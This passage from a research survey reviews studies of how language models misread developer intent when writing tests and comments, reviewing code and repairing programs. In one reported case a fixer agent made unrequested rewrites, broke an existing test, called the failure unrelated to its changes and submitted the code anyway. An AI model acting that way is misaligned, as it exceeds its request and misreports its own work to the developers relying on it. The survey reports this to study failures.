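The percentages are low partly because few test results depend on the bug. Of the tests that passed on the buggy code, about 94% were non-discriminating, meaning they also passed on the fixed code. The problem looks larger when counted by method. On average, a model wrote at least one bug-asserting test for 62 of the 318 buggy methods, and at least one bug-finding test for only 45.

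Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, studied such tests over a project's later history. They took 145 accepted pull requests (proposed changes) from three Python projects and inserted small artificial faults into the code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but a model-written test could detect. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it, and the difference between them. It wrote a test and revised it up to six times, until the test passed on the faulty code and covered the changed lines. The table gives the percentage of tests with each result.

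| Project | Asserts the fault | Reveals the fault | Passes on both versions | Fails on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9 | 2.6 | 64.6 | 15.9 |
| Qiskit | 8.4 | 2.4 | 69.5 | 19.7 |
| pandas | 16.9 | 4.8 | 41.4 | 37.0 |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so calling the function with its default settings raised an error. The generated test passed only if the function raised that error. A programmer might have asked why the default settings were forbidden, but nothing in the workflow prompted anyone to do so.

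The researchers then reinserted each fault into later versions of the project and reran the tests that asserted the faulty behavior. At the end of the history they studied, 83–91% of these tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out of the analysis because developers had rewritten the faulty lines. A generated test ended up detecting the fault in only seven of 2,480 cases. The project's own tests later caught the fault in 36% of cases in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

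A test that asserts faulty behaviour fails when somebody corrects the code. The developer then has to work out whether the correction broke something or the test was wrong. A repair tool that treats the test as correct would put the fault back.

The comparison between tests that assert the fault and tests that reveal it reflects the workflow more than how the model reads code. The generator kept revising any test that failed on the faulty code, including those that would have revealed the fault. The few fault-revealing tests in the table are those that still failed after the last attempt, which ordinary tools would have discarded. The persistence figures also depend partly on the study's design, because the researchers reintroduced the faults themselves and no developer reviewed the generated tests. The study used artificial faults and one small model, so it can't establish how often this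 happens in practice. But tools commonly accept a test only once it passes, which removes the failure that would have made the conflict visible.

Konstantinou and colleagues studied how well models' tests detect faults in the models' own code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote solutions to Python tasks from three public benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept the faulty solution that failed the fewest benchmark tests, provided it failed no more than half. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote from the task description before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step appeared to make no difference.

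Exposure to the faulty code therefore explains part of the failure. But the tests written first, without the faulty code in the model's context, still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had selected faults that are hard to detect, and a model that misunderstands a description while writing the code may misunderstand it again while writing tests from the same description.

### Comments that models write

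Generated comments can pass a misreading on to people as well as to other models. Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) had three models describe 180 Java methods, then compared the 540 comments with the code and with the developers' own comments (*Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*). At least half of the comments from StarCoder, a third of those from GPT-3 and a fifth of those from GPT-4 contained an inaccurate statement.

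Some of these comments misdescribed behaviour that was plain in the code. Others conflicted with the use the developer intended, an error that Kang and colleagues call "hallucinating intent". For example, one method sets the compression format for an archive file. According to the generated comment, it accepts any format in a certain list, but the developer's comment allows only four of them. Neither the method nor its class shows this restriction, yet the model made a definite statement that a reader would have no reason to doubt.

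Kang and colleagues also tested nine existing methods for detecting inaccurate comments in GPT-3's output, including asking a model directly whether the comment and the code agreed. None separated accurate from inaccurate comments to a statistically significant degree. All three models that wrote the comments are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

Zhao and colleagues have since measured how often a bug passes from code into a generated description, and from there into a test. They asked models to write a docstring for each of the 318 buggy methods, then to write tests from the docstring without seeing the method's code. Two people inspected the docstrings from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Coder-Plus and found that 15% of Gemini's and 21% of Qwen's described the bug as intended behaviour. Among the methods with these docstrings, half of Gemini's and 35% of Qwen's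 had at least one test that asserted the bug. When the docstring was free of the bug, this happened for only 7% of methods with either model.

The prompt in this part of the study told the models to look for mistakes and describe a corrected version of the method. An ordinary request for documentation would probably preserve more bugs. With this prompt, 62% of Gemini's docstrings and 47% of Qwen's described the correct behaviour, even though the code did something else. The models could apparently often infer the developer's intent from the method's name and the surrounding code. Some of this success may also come from memorisation, because Defects4J is public and its fixes may have been in the training data.

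Models in effect also write comments for themselves, because a comment at the top of a program becomes part of the context for the code below it. In *Talking to Itself While Coding*, Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested when such comments help. They took comments that three stronger models had written at the top of their solutions to programming problems and put them at the start of four smaller models' answers. The smaller models then wrote the code.

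Comments from correct solutions raised the smaller models' success rate by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments from failed solutions made no reliable difference, but this is hard to interpret because the problems were so difficult that the smaller models solved almost none of them anyway. A better comparison used the same problems and changed only one key step or the algorithm's name in a correct comment. The gain disappeared for all four models. Qwen3-8B, for example, solved 53.6% of these problems without the comment, 70.8% with the correct one and 48.2% with the altered one. Comments written for a different problem reduced the success rate by 20.8 points, slightly more than random text did.

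These results are somewhat encouraging, because models mostly did about as well with a comment containing one wrong step as with no comment, and only Qwen3-8B did significantly worse. However, the success rate doesn't show whether the failed programs contained the wrong step, so the models could have copied the error into the code in some cases and ignored it in others.

The study also makes it hard to recommend that models write no comments. When Pan and colleagues forbade comments, three models that normally begin with a block of them lost 6.9 to 14.5 points. But asking a model to write more or better comments seldom helped. Among the four smaller models, only Qwen3-8B improved significantly under any such prompt, and it gained about a quarter of what it had gained from another model's correct comments. A model's own comments can only pass on what it has already worked out, including its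 mistakes.

### How well programmers judge generated assertions

A person who reviews the generated tests could stop a misreading from spreading. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how reliably people do this. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a docstring and a generated postcondition, an assertion that should hold for every result the function returns. The participants had to decide whether the postcondition was correct, assuming the function itself was.

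Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 in both cases. The largest difference was for a function that returns the common elements of two lists in order and without duplicates. There, 92% of the participants who saw the correct postcondition judged it correct, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one noticed the mistake. The incorrect version looks reasonable but fails if the first list contains a shared element twice.

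Participants approved 73.9% of the correct postconditions and 51.0% of the incorrect ones, so a reviewer's approval is weak evidence that a postcondition is correct. If a postcondition is equally likely to be correct or incorrect, one approval raises the probability that it is correct from 50% to only 59%. Experience with Python, assertions or language models didn't predict who would do better.

Kaufman and colleagues also attached generated comments to some of the postconditions, expecting them to help, but overall they didn't, even when they were accurate. Participants who saw comments that left out one of the postcondition's requirements were less accurate than those who saw exact comments, and more confident than those who saw no comment.

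In a second study, ten programmers thought aloud while judging five postconditions each. In 31 of the 50 cases, they read the description first and then checked the code against it. They often compared the postcondition with the function clause by clause. This works when a requirement is visibly missing, but it would not help the reviewer of `check`, because the comment, test and function match in every clause.

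The participants knew that the function was correct and had an accurate docstring, advantages that reviewers often lack. But a postcondition is harder to read than `assert check(3) == True`, so people may do better with ordinary unit tests. The postconditions came from older OpenAI models, and newer models may make fewer mistakes or less obvious ones. The researchers designed the experiment to study comments and noticed the difference between correct and incorrect postconditions only during the analysis, so the result should be replicated. The difference is large, though, and unlikely to be due to chance.

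### Errors followed through more than one step

Researchers have measured most of these links separately. No published experiment appears to have followed a single conflict from comment to test to repair to review, though one may exist. The docstring experiment by Zhao and colleagues covers two links, from code to description and from description to test.

*Poison Valleys* (Skarich, 2026) comes closest to tracing a single error along a chain. Skarich invented plausible but wrong ideas about how a piece of software should work and planted them in a model's initial hypothesis, its plan for the change, or both while it repaired code. The experiment used 1,844 model requests on two artificial Python tasks, one about a queue stored on disk and the other about finding shortest paths. Moving the wrong idea from the hypothesis to the plan increased failures by 32.2% in the queue task and 28.9% in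 the path task.

A model therefore seems more likely to recover from a wrong idea while the idea is still a hypothesis than after it has become a plan. This fits the `check` illustration, where the mistake became harder to detect with each step. But the chain in Skarich's experiment stays within one repair, and the researcher supplied the wrong ideas. A model might be less likely to abandon a wrong idea it formed itself, because the evidence that suggested the idea is still there.

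Errors can also persist when the tests are right. In one case from *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, the study of models that receive incorrect repair instructions, a bug that entered in the model's first attempt was still there after five further attempts to correct the program, each prompted by the same failing test. In another case, the model replaced the whole algorithm and edited the wrong comparison, but never found the counting mistake that caused the failure.

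Multiplying the rates from these studies would not reliably estimate how often an error survives a whole workflow, because the rates come from different models, languages and kinds of fault. The errors that reach a reviewer are also not a random sample, since the tests have already caught the obvious ones. A reviewer who misses half of a mixed set of wrong assertions may miss more of those that remain.

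## Experiments on code review

The reviewer in the `check` example approved a change that broke the function. Judging wrong code to be correct is called a false acceptance, while judging correct code to be wrong is a false rejection. A false rejection doesn't introduce a fault by itself, but a developer or repair tool that acts on it may rewrite code that already did what the developer wanted.

### Verdicts on correct and faulty functions

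Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models make each error. They used more than 700 Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. They paired each task's short description of what a function should do with one correct and one faulty implementation. A model saw the description and one of the implementations, and had to say whether the code met the requirement. It had no tests and couldn't run the code.

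Five models answered three versions of the prompt. The shortest asked only for a verdict of Yes or No. Another asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. The longest asked for a verdict and, if the verdict was No, an explanation and a corrected version of the function. Jin and Chen then calculated two error rates:

False rejection rate = correct functions the model rejects ÷ all correct functions

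False acceptance rate = faulty functions the model accepts ÷ all faulty functions

The table gives the results for HumanEval in percent.

| Model | False rejection: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptance: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
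| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

GPT-4o changed the most. With the shortest prompt, it rejected 43 correct functions and accepted four faulty ones. With the longest, it rejected 120 correct functions and accepted no faulty ones. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. The other two commercial models changed less. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 58.5% to 62.3% on MBPP and from 40% to 50% on QuixBugs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 34.7% to 39.6% on MBPP and from 25% to 32.5% on QuixBugs.

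Asking for an explanation as well as a verdict had mixed effects, and it made Mistral Small less likely to reject correct code on all three collections. But asking for a fix too made every model more likely to reject correct code on every collection than asking for a verdict alone.

The experiment didn't test whether reasoning makes models worse reviewers. The prompts asked for the verdict first, so an explanation written afterwards could not have changed it. The request for an explanation must itself have made the models stricter. One possible reason is that the longest prompt gives instructions only for what to do after a "No" verdict, which may suggest that the person asking expects a fault. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a prompt can signal different review criteria in this way.

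Half the functions in the experiment were faulty, which makes a strict reviewer look more useful than it would be in a project where most code is correct. If nine out of ten functions were correct and GPT-4o rejected correct and faulty functions at the same rates as on HumanEval, 29% of its rejections would be right with the shortest prompt and only 13% with the longest.

In some kinds of checking, models lean towards acceptance rather than rejection. *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026) had 14 models decide whether programs satisfied formal properties, such as always terminating. In 1,069 of their 1,217 wrong answers, the models accepted a program that violated the property. In the other 148, they reported a violation that didn't exist. The ratio depends partly on how many of the programs had violations. A formal property also leaves a model little room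 to invent further requirements, which may help explain why so few of the errors were false rejections.

### What the false rejections claimed

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by main claim. The last column of the table separates claims that are wrong about developer intent from those that are wrong about the code.

| Main claim | Share of false rejections | What the model got wrong |
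|---|---|---|
| The algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% | the code |
| The code violates a requirement that the description doesn't contain | 14.1% | developer intent |
| The code has a boundary error, such as `<` instead of `<=` | 13.2% | the code |
| The code violates a requirement that the model misread | 11.7% | developer intent |
| Other claims | 12.8% | mixed |

On this division, about 26% of the false rejections were misreadings of intent and 61% were errors about the code. The true share of misreadings could be larger. For example, when a model rejects a sorting function for not removing duplicates, the error appears to be about the algorithm, but the actual mistake is about whether the developer wanted duplicates removed. The remaining 12.8% also includes explanations based on an assumed stricter input type or on an edge case that the description never mentions. Complaints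 about style and speed were rare.

Jin and Chen also used GPT-4o to check whether each explanation supported the verdict. They found 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, and in 93% of these it rejected the code but explained why the code was right. Gemini 2.0 Flash had 147 contradictions, and in 88% of these it answered Yes and then described faults in the code.

When GPT-4o correctly rejected a faulty HumanEval function, its explanation described the symptom correctly in 98.2% of cases but named the right type of bug in only 59.1%. The bug-type measure may be too harsh, because an explanation can fail it and still be enough for a developer to fix the function. In one example, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The explanation identified the faulty condition and gave the right one, but counted as a mismatch because it described the bug as missing logic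 instead of a wrong value.

### Testing the proposed fix

Jin and Chen also proposed a filter that checks a rejection by running code. When a model rejects a function and offers a fix, the filter runs the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o writes from the description. There are four possible results:

- If both versions pass and behave the same way, the fix was unnecessary and the verdict changes to Yes.
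- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix introduced a fault and the verdict also changes to Yes.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter relies on the benchmark's tests alone and has the model judge again, up to twice. The rejection stands if this doesn't settle the matter.

Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 46.0% to 8.7%. But its rate in the main experiment, with the same prompt and collection, was ten points lower than that 46.0%, so the rates seem to vary considerably between runs.

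These gains would probably be smaller in a real project. The benchmark's tests establish whether a function is correct, so the filter has access to something close to an answer key, and a team with tests that good would hardly need the model's verdict. Without such tests, the filter would depend on generated ones, which can repeat the model's misreading of the description. The filter also cannot catch false acceptances, because it runs only after the model rejects a function.

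In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) tried to reduce false rejections by changing the prompt. One prompt had the model summarise what the program should do, describe what the code does, and compare the two, without requesting a fix. GPT-4o's false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 47.6% with the verdict-only prompt to 14.6% with this one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate stayed at 22.0%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate on MBPP rose by four percentage points.

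Separating the requirement from the code is a sensible precaution against confusing them, but this study used only correct code, so it can't show whether the new prompt also made the models accept more faulty code. The absolute rates also warrant caution, because GPT-4o's verdict-only rate on HumanEval was 47.6% in this study and 26.2% in the later one. Small differences in prompts or data can change the rates as much as the effects under study.

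### Comments and names that influence the verdict

Unlike the previous experiments, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) added deliberately false comments to code, which brings it closer to the conflicts that Abdelsalam and colleagues studied. It used 200 programming contest problems for each of five programming languages, with one correct and one faulty human-written solution to each problem. The researchers removed the original comments, then altered the code in six ways that didn't affect what it does. The model always received an accurate description of the task. The table gives GPT-4o's results for Python in percent.

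| Alteration | Correct code accepted | Faulty code rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 63.1 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 82.5 |
| Comment suggesting that the author is a beginner | 79.6 | 71.0 |
| Comment stating "Correct code" | 92.2 | 51.0 |
| Comment suggesting that the author is an expert | 84.6 | 60.8 |
| Random variable names | 87.3 | 55.4 |
| A function that the program never uses | 77.7 | 67.2 |

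The comments that misdescribed the task had the largest effect, reducing GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java code by 26.7 percentage points. The model apparently took the false comment as evidence that the code solved the wrong problem. The same tendency to follow descriptive cues appears in output prediction, and in review it causes false rejections. The comment "Correct code" had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o accepted almost half of the faulty Python solutions that carried it.

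In this table, the false comments changed how strict GPT-4o was more than how well it distinguished correct from faulty code. Its average accuracy over the two groups was 73.9% without alterations, 71.5% with the misdescribed task and 71.6% with the claim of correctness. Reporting only overall accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of correct and faulty programs could therefore hide most of the effect.

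Only some of these effects involve developer intent. A comment that misdescribes the task suggests a different purpose for the program, but a comment about the author's experience doesn't describe what the program should do. Random variable names made several models more lenient, even though such names remove information that a reviewer would want.

Moon and colleagues also tried having Gemini 2.0 Flash write test cases before giving its verdict. A comment misdescribing the task then lowered its acceptance of correct Python code by 3.3 percentage points instead of 10.8. But the new prompt also made the model stricter overall, so it accepted only 60.5% of the correct programs with misleading comments, compared with 68.8% under the original prompt.

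The judges in this experiment were models from 2024 and early 2025. More recently, *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that every model it tested as a judge of code was sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

### From short functions to pull requests

Jin and Chen acknowledge that their results may not transfer to larger codebases. A HumanEval task has a requirement of a few sentences and a program that fits on a screen, while the reviewer of a real change usually sees edits to a much larger program. Whoever made the change also wrote its description and may have misunderstood the requirement. Other evidence of what the developer wanted may be in an issue report or a distant file. Jin and Chen also note that a benchmark's correct solution may reflect only one of several valid readings of the task description, in which case a "false" rejection could be a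 reasonable objection.

In *CR-Bench*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested AI code review on real pull requests. They took bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of issue reports and fixes from open-source Python projects, and traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. The reviewing agent saw that pull request but was not told what the bug was. A language model then classified each of the agent's comments as a report of the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. One type of agent wrote its review in a single pass, while the other, a Reflexion agent, repeatedly searched for bugs it had missed and revised its comments.

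On 174 pull requests, the repeated search raised the share of known bugs that GPT-5.2 found from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the ratio of useful to noisy comments fell from 5.1 to 1.95. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the share of bugs found rose from 18.4% to 27.6%, and the ratio fell from 2.9 to 0.9. Pereira and colleagues concluded that an agent pushed to find more bugs also produces more spurious findings.

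*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers' next version of the benchmark, doesn't support that conclusion. For all four models tested, self-reflection increased both the share of known bugs found and the share of useful comments. The researchers had also switched from one judge model to three, which agreed on which agents were better but not on how many comments were useful. Three human experts who labelled 60 comments often disagreed as well. The apparent trade-off may therefore depend on who decides which comments are spurious.

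In the newer version, the best agents still found only about a third of the known bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful. A developer who reads sensible comments from such a tool could easily overestimate how many bugs it catches.

Spurious findings are also hard to count because a comment that matches no reference comment may still be right. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compared a review tool with others on 1,505 reference comments. Between 25% and 38% of the tool's comments matched a reference, compared with 7–8% of Claude Code's. The tool's own developers ran the comparison.

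Newer models find more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects, each with a human-confirmed bug. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs within its five highest-ranked comments, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on 800 tasks from a company's private code, where reviewers more often needed knowledge of the wider project. Some agents also trusted misleading comments or pull request descriptions, which suggests that better models can still be misled by false statements of intent, though the researchers reported this qualitatively, without a rate.

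Every task in this benchmark contains a bug, so it measures missed bugs but not false rejections. Nobody appears to have repeated Jin and Chen's paired experiment on the leading models of 2026. The most recent model they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, still rejected more than a quarter of the correct HumanEval functions with each prompt.

CR-Bench used a model to remove bugs that a reviewer couldn't recognise from the code change alone. This makes the test fairer, but the excluded cases are probably the ones where a reviewer most needs to work out what the developer wanted.

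### When an agent acts on a review

In Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026), one agent wrote a patch, a second reviewed it, and a third, the fixer, responded to the review. Imbue, a company that builds tools of this kind, took the tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real projects. The agents shared no conversation, so the fixer had to infer what the developer wanted from the task, the patch and the review.

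In one task, the browser qutebrowser misread colours because it scaled hue percentages wrongly. Claude Opus wrote a patch that passed every test. The reviewer pointed out that the patch added no regression tests and asked for tests of percentages and boundary values. The fixer, a weaker Claude Sonnet model, added them but also rewrote how the code rounds numbers, which nobody had requested. An existing test for the colour `rgba(255, 255, 255, 1.0)` then failed. The fixer noted the failure, said it was unrelated to its changes and submitted the code.

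The fixer made two separate mistakes. It exceeded the request, which may mean it misjudged what the developer wanted changed. It also did not recognise that its own edit had broken the test, which is an error about the code. The reviewer hadn't misread anything, so a more accurate reviewer would not have prevented the damage.

Such damage was uncommon. The review and fix made no statistically significant difference to the mean score, and more than 70% of trials ended with the same score as before. The review helped in some tasks. For example, one patch for Ansible, a tool for managing computers, went from passing 22 of 23 tests to passing all of them with every fixer that Imbue tried. In a separate experiment on 15 patches that already passed all their tests, the reviewer found issues in eight, mostly missing tests, and one patch became worse after the fixer responded. One case in 15 is too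 little evidence to estimate how often this happens.

Longer reviews led Sonnet to make larger changes. It changed 46 lines on average after a full review and 19 after a summary, while Opus changed 11 and 9. In another Ansible task, Sonnet corrected four lines after the summary, and the patch still passed 16 of 17 tests. After the full review of the same patch, Sonnet rewrote 113 lines across eight files, and the result passed only eight tests. The full review contained more accurate information about the faults, but Sonnet used it to design its own solution.

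Imbue also softened the fixer's instructions. It had originally told the fixer to fix the issues the reviewer had identified. In the new versions, it told the fixer to address an issue only when confident that the fix was correct, or to skip anything it might not be able to change safely. All the new versions reduced Sonnet's excess changes and eliminated its severe regressions, but hardly affected Opus. The exact wording made little difference as long as the fixer was allowed to leave an issue alone. However, somebody else then has to deal with the skipped issues, which may include real bugs.

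## Experiments on automated program repair

A repair tool edits the program, so a wrong guess about developer intent goes into the code, whereas a reviewer who misjudges a function leaves the code unchanged. Whether the wrong guess stays in the code depends largely on what the tool checks its patches against.

### The repair loop

Most repair systems work in a loop. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVIACT*, describe a recent one:

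1. Reproduce the failure by running a test that the faulty program fails.
2. Locate the code most likely to be responsible, using the error message and the connections between functions.
3. Write a patch for that code and check that it compiles.
4. Rerun the failing test. If it still fails, revise the patch, and after repeated failures return to step 2.
5. Run the rest of the tests, and accept the patch if they all pass.

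The test chosen in step 1 sets the goal for the repair loop. Defects4J supplies a failing test for each bug, while for SWE-bench a language model writes one from the issue report. If the model misreads the report, the loop will work towards the wrong behaviour and stop once a patch produces it. The benchmark's own tests may catch the error during scoring, but a team using such a tool on a new issue has no prepared tests to catch it.

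Even a patch that passes good tests is only plausible, because the tests try only some of the possible inputs.

### A passing patch with the wrong behaviour

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, give an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy's `Point2D`, which represents a point in the plane, should reject imaginary coordinates. A user reported that with automatic evaluation switched off, even the point (1, 2) caused an error about imaginary coordinates. The check behind the error computes `im(a)`, the imaginary part of each numerical coordinate `a`, and rejects the point if Python treats any result as true. Normally, only a nonzero imaginary part counts as true, but with evaluation off, `im(a)` always returns something that counts as true, so real coordinates fail too. The developers corrected the condition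 so that it tests whether the imaginary part is known to be nonzero. CodeStory, an AI repair tool, instead skipped the whole check whenever evaluation was off.

| Coordinates, with evaluation off | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Developers' fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error | creates the point | creates the point |
| (*i*, 1) | error | creates the point | error |

The benchmark's tests passed under both patches, so they were non-discriminating. Only a test like the second row would have exposed the difference.

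CodeStory's patch does what the user asked for, but it also removes a safeguard that the user never mentioned. Either of two mistakes could have led to this patch. The model may have wrongly inferred that developers don't want the check when evaluation is off, or it may have known that they do want it but failed to work out why `im(a)` misbehaved.

### Blind repair

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied a repair loop with no tests. They used 20 programming contest problems, with 40 human-submitted C++ programs for each. A model received one program, with a note that it might or might not contain bugs, and either fixed it or reported that it found none. The result then went back to the model as a new program, without any record of the earlier edits.

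The model didn't see the contest problem either, so it had to infer the code's purpose from the code itself. Most real repair tasks are not underspecified in this way.

Hidden tests classified each version as correct or incorrect. The repair rate is the share of incorrect programs that became correct in the next round, and the damage rate is the share of correct programs that became incorrect. The table gives both rates as percentages for runs without random sampling. The models either fixed one bug per round or rewrote the whole file.

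| Model | Edit | Program at the start | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | one bug | correct | 6.2 | 29.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | one bug | incorrect | 2.3 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | whole file | correct | 4.0 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | whole file | incorrect | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | one bug | correct | 4.1 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | one bug | incorrect | 0.4 | 44.0 |
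| Qwen2.5 7B | whole file | correct | 1.6 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | whole file | incorrect | 1.9 | 6.3 |

Damage was more likely than repair in every row but one. Random sampling lowered all the rates, but damage was then more likely than repair in every case.

Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model often expects one correct way of writing a program and treats other correct ways as mistakes. They found a direction in Qwen's internal states that tracks the model's belief that a program contains a bug. When they pushed the states away from this direction, the model stopped editing, so all the correct programs stayed correct but none of the incorrect ones improved. Suppressing the belief therefore did not help the model tell real bugs from imagined ones.

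Some repair loops never settled on a final version. In one, Gemini changed the length of a domain name from `l - k + 1` to `l - k`, changed it back in the next round, and would have continued forever. The reason it gave for each edit was an objection to the formula it was introducing. Without a record of its last edit, the model couldn't detect that it was undoing its own work. These cycles were more common when it fixed one bug at a time. Some alternated between a correct and an incorrect version, so whether the final program worked depended on when somebody stopped the loop.

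### What constant rates would imply

A simple model shows where such a loop could lead. It is an illustration and not a result from the study. Suppose every incorrect program has the same chance *r* of becoming correct in each round, and every correct program has the same chance *d* of becoming incorrect. If a share *p* of the programs is correct now, then after one more round:

next share correct = *p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*

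The share stops changing when the losses, *p* × *d*, equal the gains, (1 − *p*) × *r*. Solving for *p* gives:

long-run share correct = *r* ÷ (*r* + *d*)

With the rates in the first row of the table, this is 0.062 ÷ 0.355, or 17%. If all the programs started out correct, 71% would be correct after one round and 27% after five.

Whether blind repair improves a project depends on the share of its functions that already work, as well as on the repair and damage rates. In the one row where repair was more likely than damage, the long-run share of working functions is 58%, so that loop would make a project worse if more than 58% of its functions already worked. If 90% of them worked, the repair rate would have to be more than nine times the damage rate for blind repair to help.

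The table shows that real rates aren't constant. For Gemini's whole-file edits, the rates from incorrect starting programs give a long-run share of 58%, while those from correct ones give 20%. In the simple model, which assumes constant rates, the two shares would be equal. Many programs also reach a version that the language model no longer changes. The exact percentages are therefore not forecasts for any real tool.

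### Informed repair

Repair works much better when tests guide it. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), seven models wrote solutions to short Python tasks. When a solution failed, the model received the task description, its previous code and the error message, and tried again, up to four times. This raised the share of solved tasks by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. Even Llama 3.1 8B, about the size of the Qwen model in the blind loop, gained 9.8 points on HumanEval and 16.0 on MBPP.

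The results are compatible because Arimbur's loop stopped as soon as the tests passed. No model could damage a passing solution, so the damage rate was zero by design. The same tests provided both the feedback and the final score, so a solution based on a misreading of the description would count as a success if it passed them.

The value of the error messages is harder to establish. Arimbur also had four of the models write five independent solutions without any feedback and counted a task as solved if one of them passed. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better this way (79.9% compared with 76.8% on HumanEval), Qwen3 32B did equally well both ways, and the other two did 2.4 and 3.6 points worse. Much of the tests' benefit apparently came from showing the models when to stop. However, the independent solutions used more random sampling, so the comparison isn't exact.

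Arimbur also found that the models repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name but only about 45% of failed assertions on HumanEval. An undefined name is a mistake whatever the developer wanted. A failed assertion means the code ran but gave the wrong answer, and to fix it the model has to work out what the right answer is and why.

In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix 832 bugs from Defects4J. In the baseline, each model saw only the faulty functions. In another setting, it also saw the tests that failed because of the bug. With the failing tests, the share of patches that passed all the developers' tests rose from 26.3% to 46.5% for GPT-5, from 21.0% to 37.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 21.4% to 35.2% for Claude. The failing tests were also part of the final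 check, so some of the extra patches may be fitted to those tests without correctly fixing the bug.

Evidence also helps more when the system has to act on it. Meng and colleagues' full loop resolved 81.0% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite. A version that gave the agent the same test results and compiler messages but let it proceed regardless of them resolved 72.7%.

### Hallucinations during repair

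Cai and colleagues mainly studied hallucination, which they define as output that looks plausible but doesn't fit the available evidence. In practice, they counted a patch as a hallucination if it failed to compile, failed a test or departed from the behaviour the developers intended. They inspected 812 repairs by hand and found a hallucination in 590 (72.7%).

| What was wrong with the patch | Share of the 590 |
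|---|---|
| It changed code that didn't cause the bug | 45.9% |
| It changed the right code but took a fundamentally wrong approach | 18.5% |
| It didn't compile | 15.3% |
| It fixed only some of the places or cases that needed fixing | 8.8% |
| It used a wrong condition or limit | 3.4% |
| It used an existing function incorrectly | 2.5% |
| It added conditions that the developers' fix doesn't have | 2.4% |
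| It dealt only with the situation in the failing test | 2.0% |
| Other faults | 1.2% |

These categories describe how a patch differs from the developers' fix, not what the model took the developers' intent to be. The largest category mostly concerns finding the cause of a failure. A model can correctly infer what a function should return and still look for the fault in the wrong line. Patches that take a wrong approach in the right place are more likely to reflect wrong guesses about intent, but some of those will also come from poor reasoning about the code.

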